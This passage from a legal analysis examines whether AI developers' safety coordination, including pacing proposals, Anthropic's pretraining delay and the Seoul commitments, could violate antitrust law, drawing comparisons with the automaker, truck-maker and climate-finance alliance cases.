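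The view that milder steps are legally safe has respectable support. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Specialists were still debating how to treat agreements about speed in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Because experts dispute how the rule applies, it is hard to infer that anyone knowingly broke it.

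Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are less charitable and call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Even if they are right about the motive, it would not help the plaintiffs much. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate the Sherman Act, even when their purpose is to eliminate competition. But the Court allowed trial judges to admit such efforts as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct. The plaintiffs can therefore probably use the request this way, which is consistent with their position that the companies were free to ask for an exemption. The request can only help explain an agreement, however, that they have proved by other means.

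### Part 2 and the delayed training run

On November 30, when his company was already a defendant, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. On pacing, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as proposing to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind every developer without requiring them to make commitments to one another.

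Amodei also restated his September plan in slightly different words. He had originally proposed that companies coordinate with one another on limits to progress. In the new version, "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". Governments would therefore help run the arrangement instead of only supporting it, which is much safer for a company facing a Section 1 claim. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, though he may only have been summarizing.

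Anthropic meanwhile moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the company's explanation that its next generation of models required better alignment and better protection against theft of the model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

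Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. He described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and the wording of the delay supports that description, since neither its start nor its end depends on a rival. Anthropic's essay in June, by contrast, had made a pause depend on other developers stopping too. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote, also without any condition about competitors, that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop".

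The plaintiffs might still cite the delay as evidence of an agreement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and they could quote him to argue that no company would give up that much time without an assurance from its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. Because Anthropic's other research continues, his group's model suggests that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to do more, perhaps delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept to it as AI took over that research. A company could plausibly accept delays of this size on its own, so they are weak evidence of a secret agreement.

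In the announcement, Anthropic told competitors roughly when it would resume, which could interest a European regulator concerned about companies revealing their plans. But Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and its new investors had an obvious reason to want to know that its next model would be late.

Amodei hopes that rivals will follow. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is ordinary competition for staff, and a developer that copied the 14-day wait to attract researchers would be acting for its own reasons.

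*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the essay's call for guardrails on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs may present this as a repeat of September 12. To the extent that both companies were asking for legislation, *Pennington* protects them. OpenAI also proposed that day that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes. That proposal is harder to defend as a request for law, and it is the part that the plaintiffs' lawyers would have most reason to quote.

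## Signing the same commitments at a government's invitation

All the companies that the *Buist* plaintiffs are suing agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, counting xAI, which made Grok at the time. Twelve other developers also agreed to the commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds. Unlike the September 2026 statements, the commitments give a plaintiff a single document with a list of rivals attached. But companies can agree to the same document without agreeing with one another, and an agreement among them would be unlawful only if it restrained trade unreasonably.

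### What the signatories might have agreed

The sixteen companies might have agreed only that each would publish a safety policy. They might have gone further and agreed to use the same thresholds, so that all would add safeguards once a model gave a certain amount of help with, say, biological weapons. Or they might have agreed that none would release a model of a certain ability until the others were ready.

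An agreement to have safety policies would require some testing and paperwork from each company but leave it free to decide what to release and when. An agreement on thresholds would limit competition more, because no company could win customers by offering what a more cautious rival held back. The harm might still be small if the safeguards were cheap and the products reached the market anyway. An agreement to withhold products together would limit output directly and carry the most serious risk of per se treatment.

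The Seoul wording shows, at most, that the companies agreed to have policies. The UK government announced that the companies would "each publish safety frameworks", and the text set a common deadline, the next AI summit in France, but no common threshold. The promise not to release a dangerous model comes closest to an agreement to withhold products together, but it applies to a company only when that company's model crosses the threshold the company set for itself. If OpenAI held back a model for that reason, the text would not require Google to hold back anything.

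The governments at Seoul, rather than the companies, took up the idea of common thresholds. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 nations, including the United States but not China, and the European Union adopted the goal of developing shared thresholds. This is some evidence that the companies had not already settled on common ones.

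### Sixteen promises or one agreement

The companies' best argument is that each made its own promise and applies it alone. Millions of people accept the same terms when they open an email account, but that does not mean they have agreed with one another. No signatory at Seoul promised anything in return for another's signature, and none may drop its commitments because a rival breaks them. New organizations joined later, and no clause requires the earlier signatories to approve them, whereas adding a party to an ordinary contract usually takes the existing parties' consent. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit, so it evidently did not need the other companies' promises to adopt one.

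A plaintiff would point out that the companies accepted one text with one deadline, and that everyone expected all of them to comply. AGORA's copy refers to them as "the undersigned organisations". Each presumably knew which competitors were signing and had reason to care, since careful testing is less of a handicap when rivals have to test too. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* likewise knew that their competitors had received the same proposal. The clauses on best practice and information sharing also give the Seoul companies a reason to keep meeting.

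The companies have the stronger argument, mainly because each had good reason to sign regardless of what the others did. A film distributor that imposed Interstate's terms alone would have lost business to the other seven, whereas a developer that published a safety framework alone would lose very little and might gain the goodwill of governments that could otherwise regulate it. A court could therefore explain the signatures without supposing that the companies had exchanged promises. Even if it found an agreement to have safety policies, the plaintiff would still have to show that customers were worse off, which would be hard when every company had kept control of its own releases.

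### Evidence of private alignment

The policies that developers publish resemble one another. In an early comparison of three of them, METR found that all planned to protect model weights from theft and specified when to run tests. Such similarities are natural among companies that answer the same list of questions and read each other's published policies. It would be more suspicious if they set the same danger thresholds, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different ones for biological weapons.

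Private messages could change this assessment. Suppose that before the French summit Alder plans to require safeguards once a model can help novices make a weapon, while Birch plans to wait until a model can help experts make one. Their safety chiefs talk, Birch writes that it will adopt the novice level if Alder keeps to it, and both companies then publish the same threshold. A plaintiff could treat that exchange as an agreement on thresholds, and the Seoul text would explain only why the companies were talking.

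The same two thresholds would be much weaker evidence of a private deal if a government had separately recommended the novice level to each company. Under the Seoul text, companies should take input from their home governments and align their thresholds with international agreements those governments have joined, so thresholds could converge without a private deal. The companies would want records showing that the government made the recommendation and that each company assessed it without first learning what its rivals would do.

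A plaintiff alleging that the companies were withholding products together would need to look at their releases as well as their policies. A developer can readily explain holding back a model because it crossed a published threshold. That explanation is unavailable if the developer's own policy would allow the release, and the delay would look worse if it began soon after a conversation with a rival.

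### The carmakers' shared signature block

The US Justice Department has already investigated whether companies that signed the same text with a government had also agreed with each other. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California regulators to voluntarily meet the state's fuel economy and tailpipe emissions targets. The Trump administration, which was trying to relax the national requirements, called the deal a "PR stunt", according to The Japan Times (2020).

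The Department's Antitrust Division began looking at the deal in early August. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse in a letter that the companies' own document had prompted the inquiry. All four carmakers had signed it in a single signature block, under text that included "we all agree". The Division wanted to know whether they had made promises to one another as well as to California. Officials also asked whether the companies had settled the outlines of the deal among themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *DOJ drops antitrust probe of auto makers in CA emissions deal*.

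The Division found that each carmaker had agreed only with California. Nothing in the Department's letter suggests that any carmaker's promise depended on what the other three did. On February 7, 2020, the Department told the companies that it had closed the investigation without taking action (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*, Reuters).

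The carmakers avoided antitrust liability because they had no agreement with one another, and the deal's environmental purpose did not affect the result. The Department told Whitehouse that an agreement among the four would have been a potential antitrust violation whatever its subject. This reasoning helps the Seoul signatories, who set their own thresholds, more than it would help developers who had promised one another to slow down.

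The case is less reassuring about how an investigation can start. Whitehouse worried that the inquiry could look like political interference, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called it a "weaponization of federal agencies". The Department denied any improper influence. Either way, the four companies spent about six months under investigation partly because of how they had laid out and worded a document. An administration that disliked an AI safety pact could similarly use the phrase "the undersigned organisations" to justify an investigation. The carmakers' case ended when an agency closed its file, so no court has endorsed the distinction that saved them.

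### What the truck makers promised

The Clean Truck Partnership of 2023 looked much more like an agreement among competitors. Its main signatories were Daimler Truck, International Motors (then called Navistar), PACCAR and Volvo, which together sell about 99% of heavy trucks in the United States. Their trade association and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, also signed.

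The manufacturers promised to follow three sets of California rules on emissions and electric-truck sales. The rules required zero-emission vehicles to rise from 5% of a manufacturer's sales of large tractors in the state in model year 2024 to 40% by 2035. A percentage requirement like this can indirectly limit diesel sales. If a manufacturer could find buyers for only 100 electric tractors in 2035, it could sell at most 150 diesel ones, unless it had spare credits or bought some from a competitor.

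In return, California changed some of its requirements. It also agreed to give manufacturers reasonable lead time before new rules and to support charging infrastructure, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB and truck and engine manufacturers announce unprecedented partnership*.

In one clause, the manufacturers went well beyond compliance with the law by promising to meet the California rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the state's power to impose them. They also promised not to challenge other states that adopted the main rules, and to sell as many zero-emission trucks as they reasonably could in any state that had adopted California's sales requirement or later did so.

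### What Nebraska alleged

Nebraska and two fuel-industry groups sued the four manufacturers and their trade association in state court on November 19, 2024. The suit relied on two state antitrust statutes worded much like Section 1. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that the partnership would reduce the supply of diesel trucks and raise their price even in Nebraska, which had not adopted California's rules. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the partnership void and bar the manufacturers from carrying it out.

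The complaint alleges two agreements. One is the partnership document itself, which the plaintiffs call an explicit agreement between competitors. The other is an earlier understanding, which they infer from the manufacturers all signing on June 28, 2023, a week before California did. The plaintiffs argue that rivals could act together like this only after a good deal of communication, and that joining was against each manufacturer's own interest and made sense only because each knew its competitors would join too.

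If that last allegation were true, the manufacturers would resemble the toy makers that stopped supplying warehouse clubs on the condition that their rivals did the same. But the complaint includes no testimony or internal message to support it, and the terms the plaintiffs quote do not make one manufacturer's duties depend on another's. The shared date is fairly weak evidence too, because companies often sign a negotiated document on the same day. The trade association's part in the negotiations helps the plaintiffs more, because the manufacturers could have learned each other's positions through their common representative.

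The manufacturers also said that until June 2025 California law already required them to meet the main standards, so the partnership had not changed what they sold. In its letter to the FTC, Daimler Truck North America (2025) argued that the negotiated changes had let it sell trucks in California that the original rules would have kept off the market. On that view, the partnership increased output compared with the original rules, even if output was lower than it would have been with no rules. AI developers could not have made the same argument about Seoul, because in May 2024 US law did not require them to set thresholds.

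### What the FTC obtained

The FTC opened its own investigation of the partnership and closed it on August 12, 2025. In its closing statement the Federal Trade Commission (2025) took the view that the manufacturers had agreed "with CARB and among themselves", using the initials of the California regulator. It had three main objections:

- Because all the important competitors had signed one document, a manufacturer might try to enforce the limits against a rival. The FTC thought that even the possibility could discourage them from competing.
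- The manufacturers had promised to keep to the rules even if California turned out to have no authority to impose them. The FTC's staff called this the "Dead Hand Provision".
- That provision gave California's elected officials no obvious way to change or remove the terms if voters came to dislike them.

Each manufacturer promised in writing to act independently of the partnership's restrictions and never to enforce them against another signatory. Each also promised not to make another agreement with a US state to limit output or emissions if a competitor could enforce the agreement, or if it would bind the manufacturer even when the state had no power to impose the limits. The trade association made similar commitments. In its letter, Daimler also promised an initial report within 60 days and annual confirmations for seven years after that.

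These commitments still allow a manufacturer to make a separate deal with a state if competitors cannot enforce it and the limits are within the state's power. The FTC focused on features that could turn a promise to the government into one among competitors. It did not restrict a company's freedom to promise a regulator that it will cut its own emissions.

Daimler disputed the FTC's reading of the partnership. It wrote that it had signed with California "as did several other" manufacturers, and that it had never had any right to enforce the document against them. The FTC closed the case without resolving this disagreement or finding a violation, and warned against taking its decision to mean that none had occurred.

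### Why the truck cases ended

The cases ended mainly because Congress had removed the reason for the partnership. California needs a federal waiver to set its own vehicle standards. It withdrew its waiver request for one of the three sets of truck rules in January 2025, and on June 12 President Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked the waivers for the other two. The manufacturers then had little reason to defend a deal that might hold them to standards the state could no longer impose.

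The manufacturers settled with their opponents in August, about two months after Trump signed the resolutions. Daimler sent its letter to the FTC on August 10. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025), filed on August 11, permanently ended Nebraska's suit. The parties agreed that federal law had voided the partnership, and the manufacturers admitted no wrongdoing. Also on August 11, the four manufacturers sued California in federal court to stop it from enforcing the partnership against them.

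California still considered the deal binding and sued for breach of contract on October 27. Four days later a federal judge, Dena Coggins, temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. Bloomberg Government's *California Blocked From Enforcing Clean Truck Emissions Deal* (2025) quotes her as finding "serious questions" about whether federal law overrides the partnership. The U.S. Department of Justice has intervened against California, which it accuses of using the partnership to get around the loss of its waivers. In June 2026 the two sides were still asking the court to decide the case without a trial, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* (2025).

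The remaining dispute is about California's powers, not antitrust. No court decided whether the truck makers had agreed with one another or harmed competition. Their concessions to the FTC are good evidence of which terms worry the agency, but poor evidence that it would have won, because the companies were giving up a deal they no longer wanted.

The Seoul commitments lack the features that worried the FTC most.

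| | Carmakers, 2019 | Truck makers, 2023 | Seoul signatories, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised what to whom | Each carmaker promised California to meet its emissions targets | The manufacturers promised California to follow its truck rules; the FTC thought they had also promised one another | Each company promised publicly to set thresholds and keep to them |
| Did a promise depend on rivals? | Not by the Justice Department's account | Not in the terms Nebraska quoted, though Nebraska alleged that each joined because the others would | No |
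| Common limit on products | State emissions targets | State emissions limits and sales percentages | None |
| Could a rival enforce it? | The Justice Department found no agreement between carmakers | The FTC feared so; Daimler denied it | The text gives no such right |
| Freedom to change course | Not an issue in the investigation | Manufacturers bound even if courts struck down the rules | Each company may change its approach if it explains why |

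### What a government's invitation is worth

California's involvement did not stop the Justice Department or the FTC from investigating. When Whitehouse asked whether the state's role exempted the carmakers' deal, the Department cited *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil*, a 1940 Supreme Court case about oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices. The Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of the scheme did not give the companies immunity, because companies could obtain it only in the way Congress had specified. Antitrust law has formal exemptions and protects companies that petition officials, but an invitation to a summit does not by itself meet the conditions for either.

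The Seoul signatories would find it especially hard to rely on their hosts for immunity. Britain and South Korea cannot waive US antitrust law. American courts have sometimes excused conduct that a foreign government compelled, but the commitments are expressly voluntary. However, the companies probably made no unlawful agreement, in which case they need no immunity.

In the current FTC's view, a worthy cause would not excuse an agreement either. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) cites the truck partnership as an example of companies reducing output in the name of environmental and social goals, and says such goals "can never justify unlawful collusion". Two other commissioners joined the statement.

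Officials can also add to the antitrust risk by carrying messages between companies. Suppose an official asks each developer privately whether it would delay its next model, then tells each one that the others will delay if it does. The official would be doing what Toys "R" Us did when it passed assurances between toy makers, and the developers' replies could be evidence of an agreement among them.

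California might try something similar, since several leading AI developers are based there. If it persuaded them to sign a joint slowdown that it had no power to order, they would repeat the part of the truck deal that most troubled the FTC. The agency has said it will intervene when private parties work with a state on a "sub-regulatory scheme to reduce competition", especially if the state's legal authority is in serious doubt.

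## Climate finance alliances: pledges, antitrust threats and withdrawals

Republican officials also used antitrust law against a much larger set of climate promises, which banks, insurers and asset managers made through alliances backed by the United Nations. Former Bank of England governor Mark Carney built the umbrella body, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), which had some 550 members by early 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Members aimed to bring the emissions behind their loans, insurance policies and investments to net zero by 2050. Each member set its own targets, much as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, and no member's promise depended on a rival's. The alliances for insurers and banks have nevertheless closed.

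### What the members signed

The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI) convened the alliances. According to UNEP FI's website, a bank could join the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) only if its chief executive signed the *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021). The statement committed the bank, "together with other peer bank signatories", to reach net zero by 2050 at the latest. The bank also had to set targets for 2030 or sooner, report on them every year and send UNEP FI its evidence for review. UNEP FI's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2021) gave members 18 months to set their first targets and another 18 to cover all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors, including coal, steel, and oil and gas.

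Within those rules, each bank chose its own climate scenario, targets and customers. A bank that measured emissions per tonne of steel, instead of total emissions, could lend more to a growing steelmaker as long as the steelmaker's plants became cleaner. BankTrack, a campaign group, complained in 2021 that joining the alliance did not oblige a bank to start cutting its fossil fuel finance immediately.

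The insurers took antitrust advice before launching the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (NZIA). According to UNEP FI, outside lawyers were already helping to shape the alliance's commitment in early 2021. The version for brokers, UNEP FI's *Statement of commitment by brokers* (2022), set the 2050 date and required new targets every five years, but left the method to "my company's discretion". Each company would set its own criteria for which activities to insure. It promised not to disclose competitively sensitive information, to take part in most of the alliance's activities, including an annual in-person meeting for senior executives, and to pay between €2,500 and €20,000 a year.

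In January 2023 the insurers' Target-Setting Protocol added deadlines. UNEP FI's *Launch of NZIA Target-Setting Protocol Version 1.0* (2023) lists five types of target in three categories. A member could:

- cut the emissions linked to its whole insurance business
- cut them sector by sector
- increase the share of its clients that had climate targets
- work with selected clients on their plans
- insure more climate solutions

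Each existing member had to adopt at least one type by July 31, 2023, and at least one from every category a year later.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative asked each signatory to support the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and to set its own 2030 target for the share of its assets it would manage in line with that goal.

Members of all three alliances accepted a common end date, a duty to set targets and the conditions of membership. Each member still decided how large its targets would be, how to meet them and whom to do business with.

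### What the attorneys general alleged

In May 2023, US state attorneys general (2023) wrote to the insurers that their commitments appeared to violate antitrust law. Utah and Louisiana led the group of 23 states, according to the Utah Attorney General (2023). The attorneys general argued that when insurers jointly attach climate conditions to their policies, they are competitors agreeing on which customers to serve, which may be an illegal boycott. They also argued that clients would have to cut production or spend more to meet those conditions, which would raise consumer prices.

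The protocol described itself as non-binding and said that members would act "independently and unilaterally". The attorneys general called such disclaimers "meaningless", arguing that what matters is what competitors agree to and then do. A sister alliance for asset owners (pension funds and insurers that invest their own money) defined "shall" in its protocol as binding but subject to each member's unilateral decision. The attorneys general criticized this too, replying that any party to a contract can choose to breach it.

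That reply is a good answer to a firm that makes a promise and cites its freedom to leave. It is less persuasive when applied to "comply or explain", the rule in both the insurers' and the banks' alliances. Under that rule, a member that missed a requirement still followed the rules if it explained why.

The boycott theory had a larger weakness, which was that the protocol named no client for members to drop. Members were to give priority to industries such as oil, gas and power, but they could meet the first deadline by insuring more climate solutions. The alliance's 29 members also wrote only about 15% of the world's insurance premiums, so an oil company that one of them refused could usually go elsewhere, though their share may have been higher in reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. A plaintiff's best quotation came from Carney, who predicted at the launch that the alliance would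 "ultimately make underwriting contingent" on clients having credible climate plans, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Re/insurance heavyweights make historic commitment to NZIA net zero alliance*. His prediction came close to describing a common refusal to insure, which the lawyers had kept out of the commitment.

The letter also cited laws in Utah and Louisiana that forbid insurers from treating customers differently for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. Those laws apply even to an insurer acting alone, so a company that left the alliance but kept its climate policy could still have broken them.

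No court ruled on the letter's theory, but New Zealand's competition regulator investigated a similar complaint from a farmers' group against five banks associated with the NZBA. *ComCom finds no evidence of cartel behaviour in banks’ involvement in Net-Zero* (Commerce Commission, 2025) reports that the banks made their own decisions, both in joining and in meeting their obligations. The five banks hold about 97% of the country's agricultural lending, so they could have hurt farmers by acting together. The complaint failed because the regulator found no evidence of unlawful coordination. The finding doesn't bind an American court, but it is the best evidence here of how such a complaint fares when an investigator examines the banks' conduct as well as their documents.

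### The wider campaign and the losses

State attorneys general also targeted banks and other financial firms. In October 2022, 19 of them demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership of the NZBA. In 2023 the Tennessee Attorney General and 21 others wrote to an alliance of financial service providers, such as index and data companies. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee began demanding records from climate investor groups in December 2022, a month before their party took control of the House. The committee's staff published a report in June 2024 accusing a "climate cartel" of collusion, and the committee then questioned more than 130 investors. A congressional committee can't bring an antitrust case, but it can make a company hand over documents that a plaintiff might later use. As of June 2023, the federal agencies that can bring such cases had not said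 whether net-zero alliances raised antitrust concerns, according to Rives and Barrett (2023).

The insurers' alliance collapsed within months, and the banks' alliance lasted two years longer. The later membership figures in the table come from Net Zero Investor's *Net Zero Insurance Alliance drops all requirements to set or publish targets*, Terra Daily, and BankTrack's *‘Net Zero banks’ turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025).

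| Date | Event | Members |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The banks' alliance launches | 43 banks |
| July 2021 | The insurers' alliance launches | 8 insurers |
| January 2022 | National Australia Bank joins | Over 100 banks |
| January 2023 | The insurers' protocol sets deadlines | 29 insurers |
| March–April 2023 | Munich Re, Zurich and Hannover Re leave | |
| May 2023 | 23 attorneys general write to the insurers | |
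| July 2023 | The insurers' alliance drops its target requirements | 12 insurers, from a peak of 30 |
| April 2024 | UNEP closes the insurers' alliance | |
| December 2024–January 2025 | The six largest US banks leave, and five Canadian banks soon follow | Peak had been nearly 150 banks |
| April 2025 | The remaining banks make their targets optional | 129 banks |
| October 2025 | The banks vote to close their alliance | |

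### How the wording changed

An early rewrite concerned coal. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, set criteria that the alliances were expected to meet, and UNEP FI checked the banks' reports against them. In June 2022 the campaign told members that phasing out unabated fossil fuels (those burned without capturing the carbon) ruled out new coal projects. By September, after warnings about antitrust law, it had removed the explicit ban and left members to choose their own approach. A shared refusal to finance coal mines was the closest these texts came to a boycott, so removing it probably reduced the legal risk more than any disclaimer could. The change also removed one of the pledge's few clear tests, since anyone could have checked whether a bank had financed a new mine without the analyst needed to judge whether its whole portfolio is on a suitable path.

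The insurers gave up more. Their January 2023 protocol "required" members to set and disclose targets by the end of July, but on July 5 the alliance announced that members had "no obligation to set or publish targets", as BusinessWorld's *UN climate alliance scraps emission rules for insurers after exodus* reports. UNEP FI's *NZIA Target-Setting Protocol Version 1.0* now describes the protocol as "a voluntary best practice guide" that insurers may use.

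Dropping the target-setting requirement removed the common duty behind most of the attorneys general's case, but also most of the reason to have an alliance. Insure Our Future, a campaign group, said the change reduced the alliance to "an empty shell", according to Insurance Day's *Net-Zero Insurance Alliance target-setting requirement dropped* (2023). The group also thought the antitrust attacks had no legal merit, which would mean the insurers had weakened their pledge to avoid a lawsuit they would have won.

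The banks changed their guidelines in stages, so it is easier to see what each change did.

| Version | On setting targets | If a bank does not | Limit on warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Banks "shall set" them | It must explain why | The Paris Agreement's goals |
| April 2024 | Banks "shall individually and independently set" them | It must explain why, but the document creates no "binding obligations" | 1.5°C |
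| April 2025 | Banks "are recommended to individually and independently set" them | It owes no explanation | Well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5°C" |

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) opened with an antitrust disclaimer and denied that members regulate "capital flows to any country, sector or industry". In 2021 a bank's published plans had to include its lending guidelines and its policies for sectors such as fossil fuels, whereas under the 2024 version they "may include" these items "as independently determined by banks". But the 2024 version was stricter in that it brought the guidelines into line with the 1.5°C limit in the signed pledge and extended them to the bonds and shares that banks help clients to issue.

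The 2024 version therefore shows that an alliance can add statements of independence without weakening its pledge. It is less certain how much the statements helped legally, because the same document listed what banks "shall" do while stating that it bound nobody, a combination the attorneys general had already dismissed. A claim of independence is more convincing when the alliance's procedures support it. For example, the asset owners' alliance did not show members one another's progress reports, according to JD Supra's *NZAOA Issues Target Setting Protocol Third Edition*, so a member could more credibly say that it set its targets alone.

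The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) replaced nearly every "shall" with "should" or "recommended". Among its overarching principles, only the one on independence kept "shall", requiring banks to act independently and individually. The alliance's chair said 90% of members had supported the changes, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specializes in sustainable lending, called the new rules "watered down" and left the alliance. After the changes, a plaintiff would have had trouble identifying any common duty, though the banks still belonged to an organization of competitors that published its membership list.

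The October vote ended that too. According to ESG Dive (2025), the banks chose to stop operating as an alliance and spend the next six to twelve months exploring how to continue the work. UNEP FI still maintains the guidance, which any bank can use. A fourth version, published in Korean as UNEP FI's *은행을 위한 기후 목표 설정 가이던스* (2026), replaced all earlier ones in February 2026. It recommends that banks use the guidance and lets UNEP FI's members request an independent review. A bank that follows it has signed nothing alongside its rivals, so it faces very little Section 1 risk, but a bank can also ignore the guidance without having to explain why.

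### Did antitrust threats cause the withdrawals?

The evidence is strongest for the insurers. When Munich Re left on March 31, 2023, its chief executive, Joachim Wenning, said that insurers had so few ways to pursue their climate goals collectively "without exposing ourselves to material antitrust risks" that it was more effective to act individually (Munich Re 2023). Three large insurers had already left when the attorneys general sent their letter, but the letter greatly accelerated the departures, and more than a dozen companies left in the next three weeks.

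The pattern of departures supports the same conclusion. *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* linked members' decisions to stay or leave to discussions in the United States, particularly for those with significant business there. Aviva, which does most of its business in Britain, Ireland and Canada, stayed and said that companies could not achieve net zero "in isolation", according to Insurance Insider's *Aviva commits to NZIA membership after exits destabilise alliance*.

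Members may also have left for commercial reasons. They had to publish their first targets by July 31, and a company that doubted it could meet one had a reason to leave before then. Most didn't explain their decision in detail. Swiss Re, a founding member, left a week after the letter without giving a reason, according to the Utah Attorney General (2023). But the deadline doesn't easily explain why so many left in the same three weeks of May and June, because members had known the date since January.

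Even if fear of antitrust law drove the insurers out, their departure does little to show whether they had broken it. Munich Re kept its own climate targets, including a 29% cut in the emissions linked to its investments by the end of 2025. By leaving, it gave up the meetings and the public association with the alliance, but avoided having to account to 23 states for its communications with other members. A company might reasonably choose to leave on those terms even if it expected to win in court. *When Chilling Contributes to Warming*, a 2022 report by the International Chamber of Commerce, had described the same reluctance among businesses to bear the cost and risk of the test cases that would establish how far they could cooperate on sustainability.

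Politics explains the banks' departures better than the wording of the alliance's guidelines does. The six largest US banks stayed in the alliance for more than two years after the attorneys general demanded their documents, then left within about two months of Donald Trump's election in November 2024. By then the guidelines were legally more cautious than the ones the banks had joined under, so if the wording had been their main worry, they would have had more reason to leave in 2022. Reclaim Finance, a campaign group, thought the banks feared criticism from the incoming administration.

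The two explanations overlap, though, because a president appoints the officials who run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the FTC. A legal theory that federal enforcers had ignored under Joe Biden became a greater risk once they might adopt it, even though the law and the pledge had not changed. The banks could decide to leave without separating the political risk from the legal one.

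The alliance's chair gave Reuters a commercial reason for loosening the rules, saying that the banks wanted them to reflect the slow pace of change in the real economy (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*). That is plausible for the banks that stayed, since a bank can hardly meet a 1.5°C target if its customers are not cutting their emissions. It does not explain why six American competitors left within a few weeks of one another. Earlier departures also contributed to later ones. Barclays said in August 2025 that, with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans.

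BlackRock gave a more explicitly legal reason when it left the asset managers' initiative in January 2025, saying that membership had brought legal inquiries and caused confusion about its practices. Texas and other states had recently sued the company over its coal investments. The initiative suspended its activities within days and later that year announced a January 2026 relaunch with a looser commitment.

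Antitrust risk was probably not the insurers' only concern, because most of their alliance's founders did not initially join a replacement that came close to removing that risk. The Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero replaced the alliance in April 2024. UNEP chairs the forum, its targets are voluntary, 16 insurance regulators agreed to advise it, and lawyers from three international firms make up its legal team, according to UNEP FI's *New UN multistakeholder forum to drive progress on the insurance transition* (2024). Nineteen insurers joined at the start, including only two of the old alliance's eight founding companies, Aviva and Generali.

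## Texas v. BlackRock and the use of public pledges as evidence

The attorneys general who wrote to the insurers never tested their theory in court. In *Texas v. BlackRock*, thirteen states are suing three of the world's largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, on a similar theory. In August 2025 a federal judge in Tyler, Texas, let most of the suit proceed, partly because the firms had signed public climate pledges. A judge has to assume at that stage that the states' allegations are true, so no court has found that the three firms agreed on anything.

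### Shares in competing coal companies

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street on November 27, 2024, and two more states joined by January 2025. The three firms own shares in nine publicly traded US coal producers. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, their combined stake in seven of the nine was between about 25% and 34%. The states allege that the firms agreed to use those shares to make the companies mine less coal, and that this raised the price of coal.

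An investor who owns part of every competing coal company may do better if they all produce less and charge more, whereas an investor in only one usually wants it to take customers from its rivals. The states therefore allege that the asset managers profited from the scheme as well as advancing their climate goals.

Their figures cover 2019 to 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5%, while the listed companies' output fell 19.2%. For coal from the South Powder River Basin, the price rose 21.2% and the listed companies' output fell 18.2%. Privately held producers in that basin increased their output 6.1%, which suggests that the listed companies could have mined more too.

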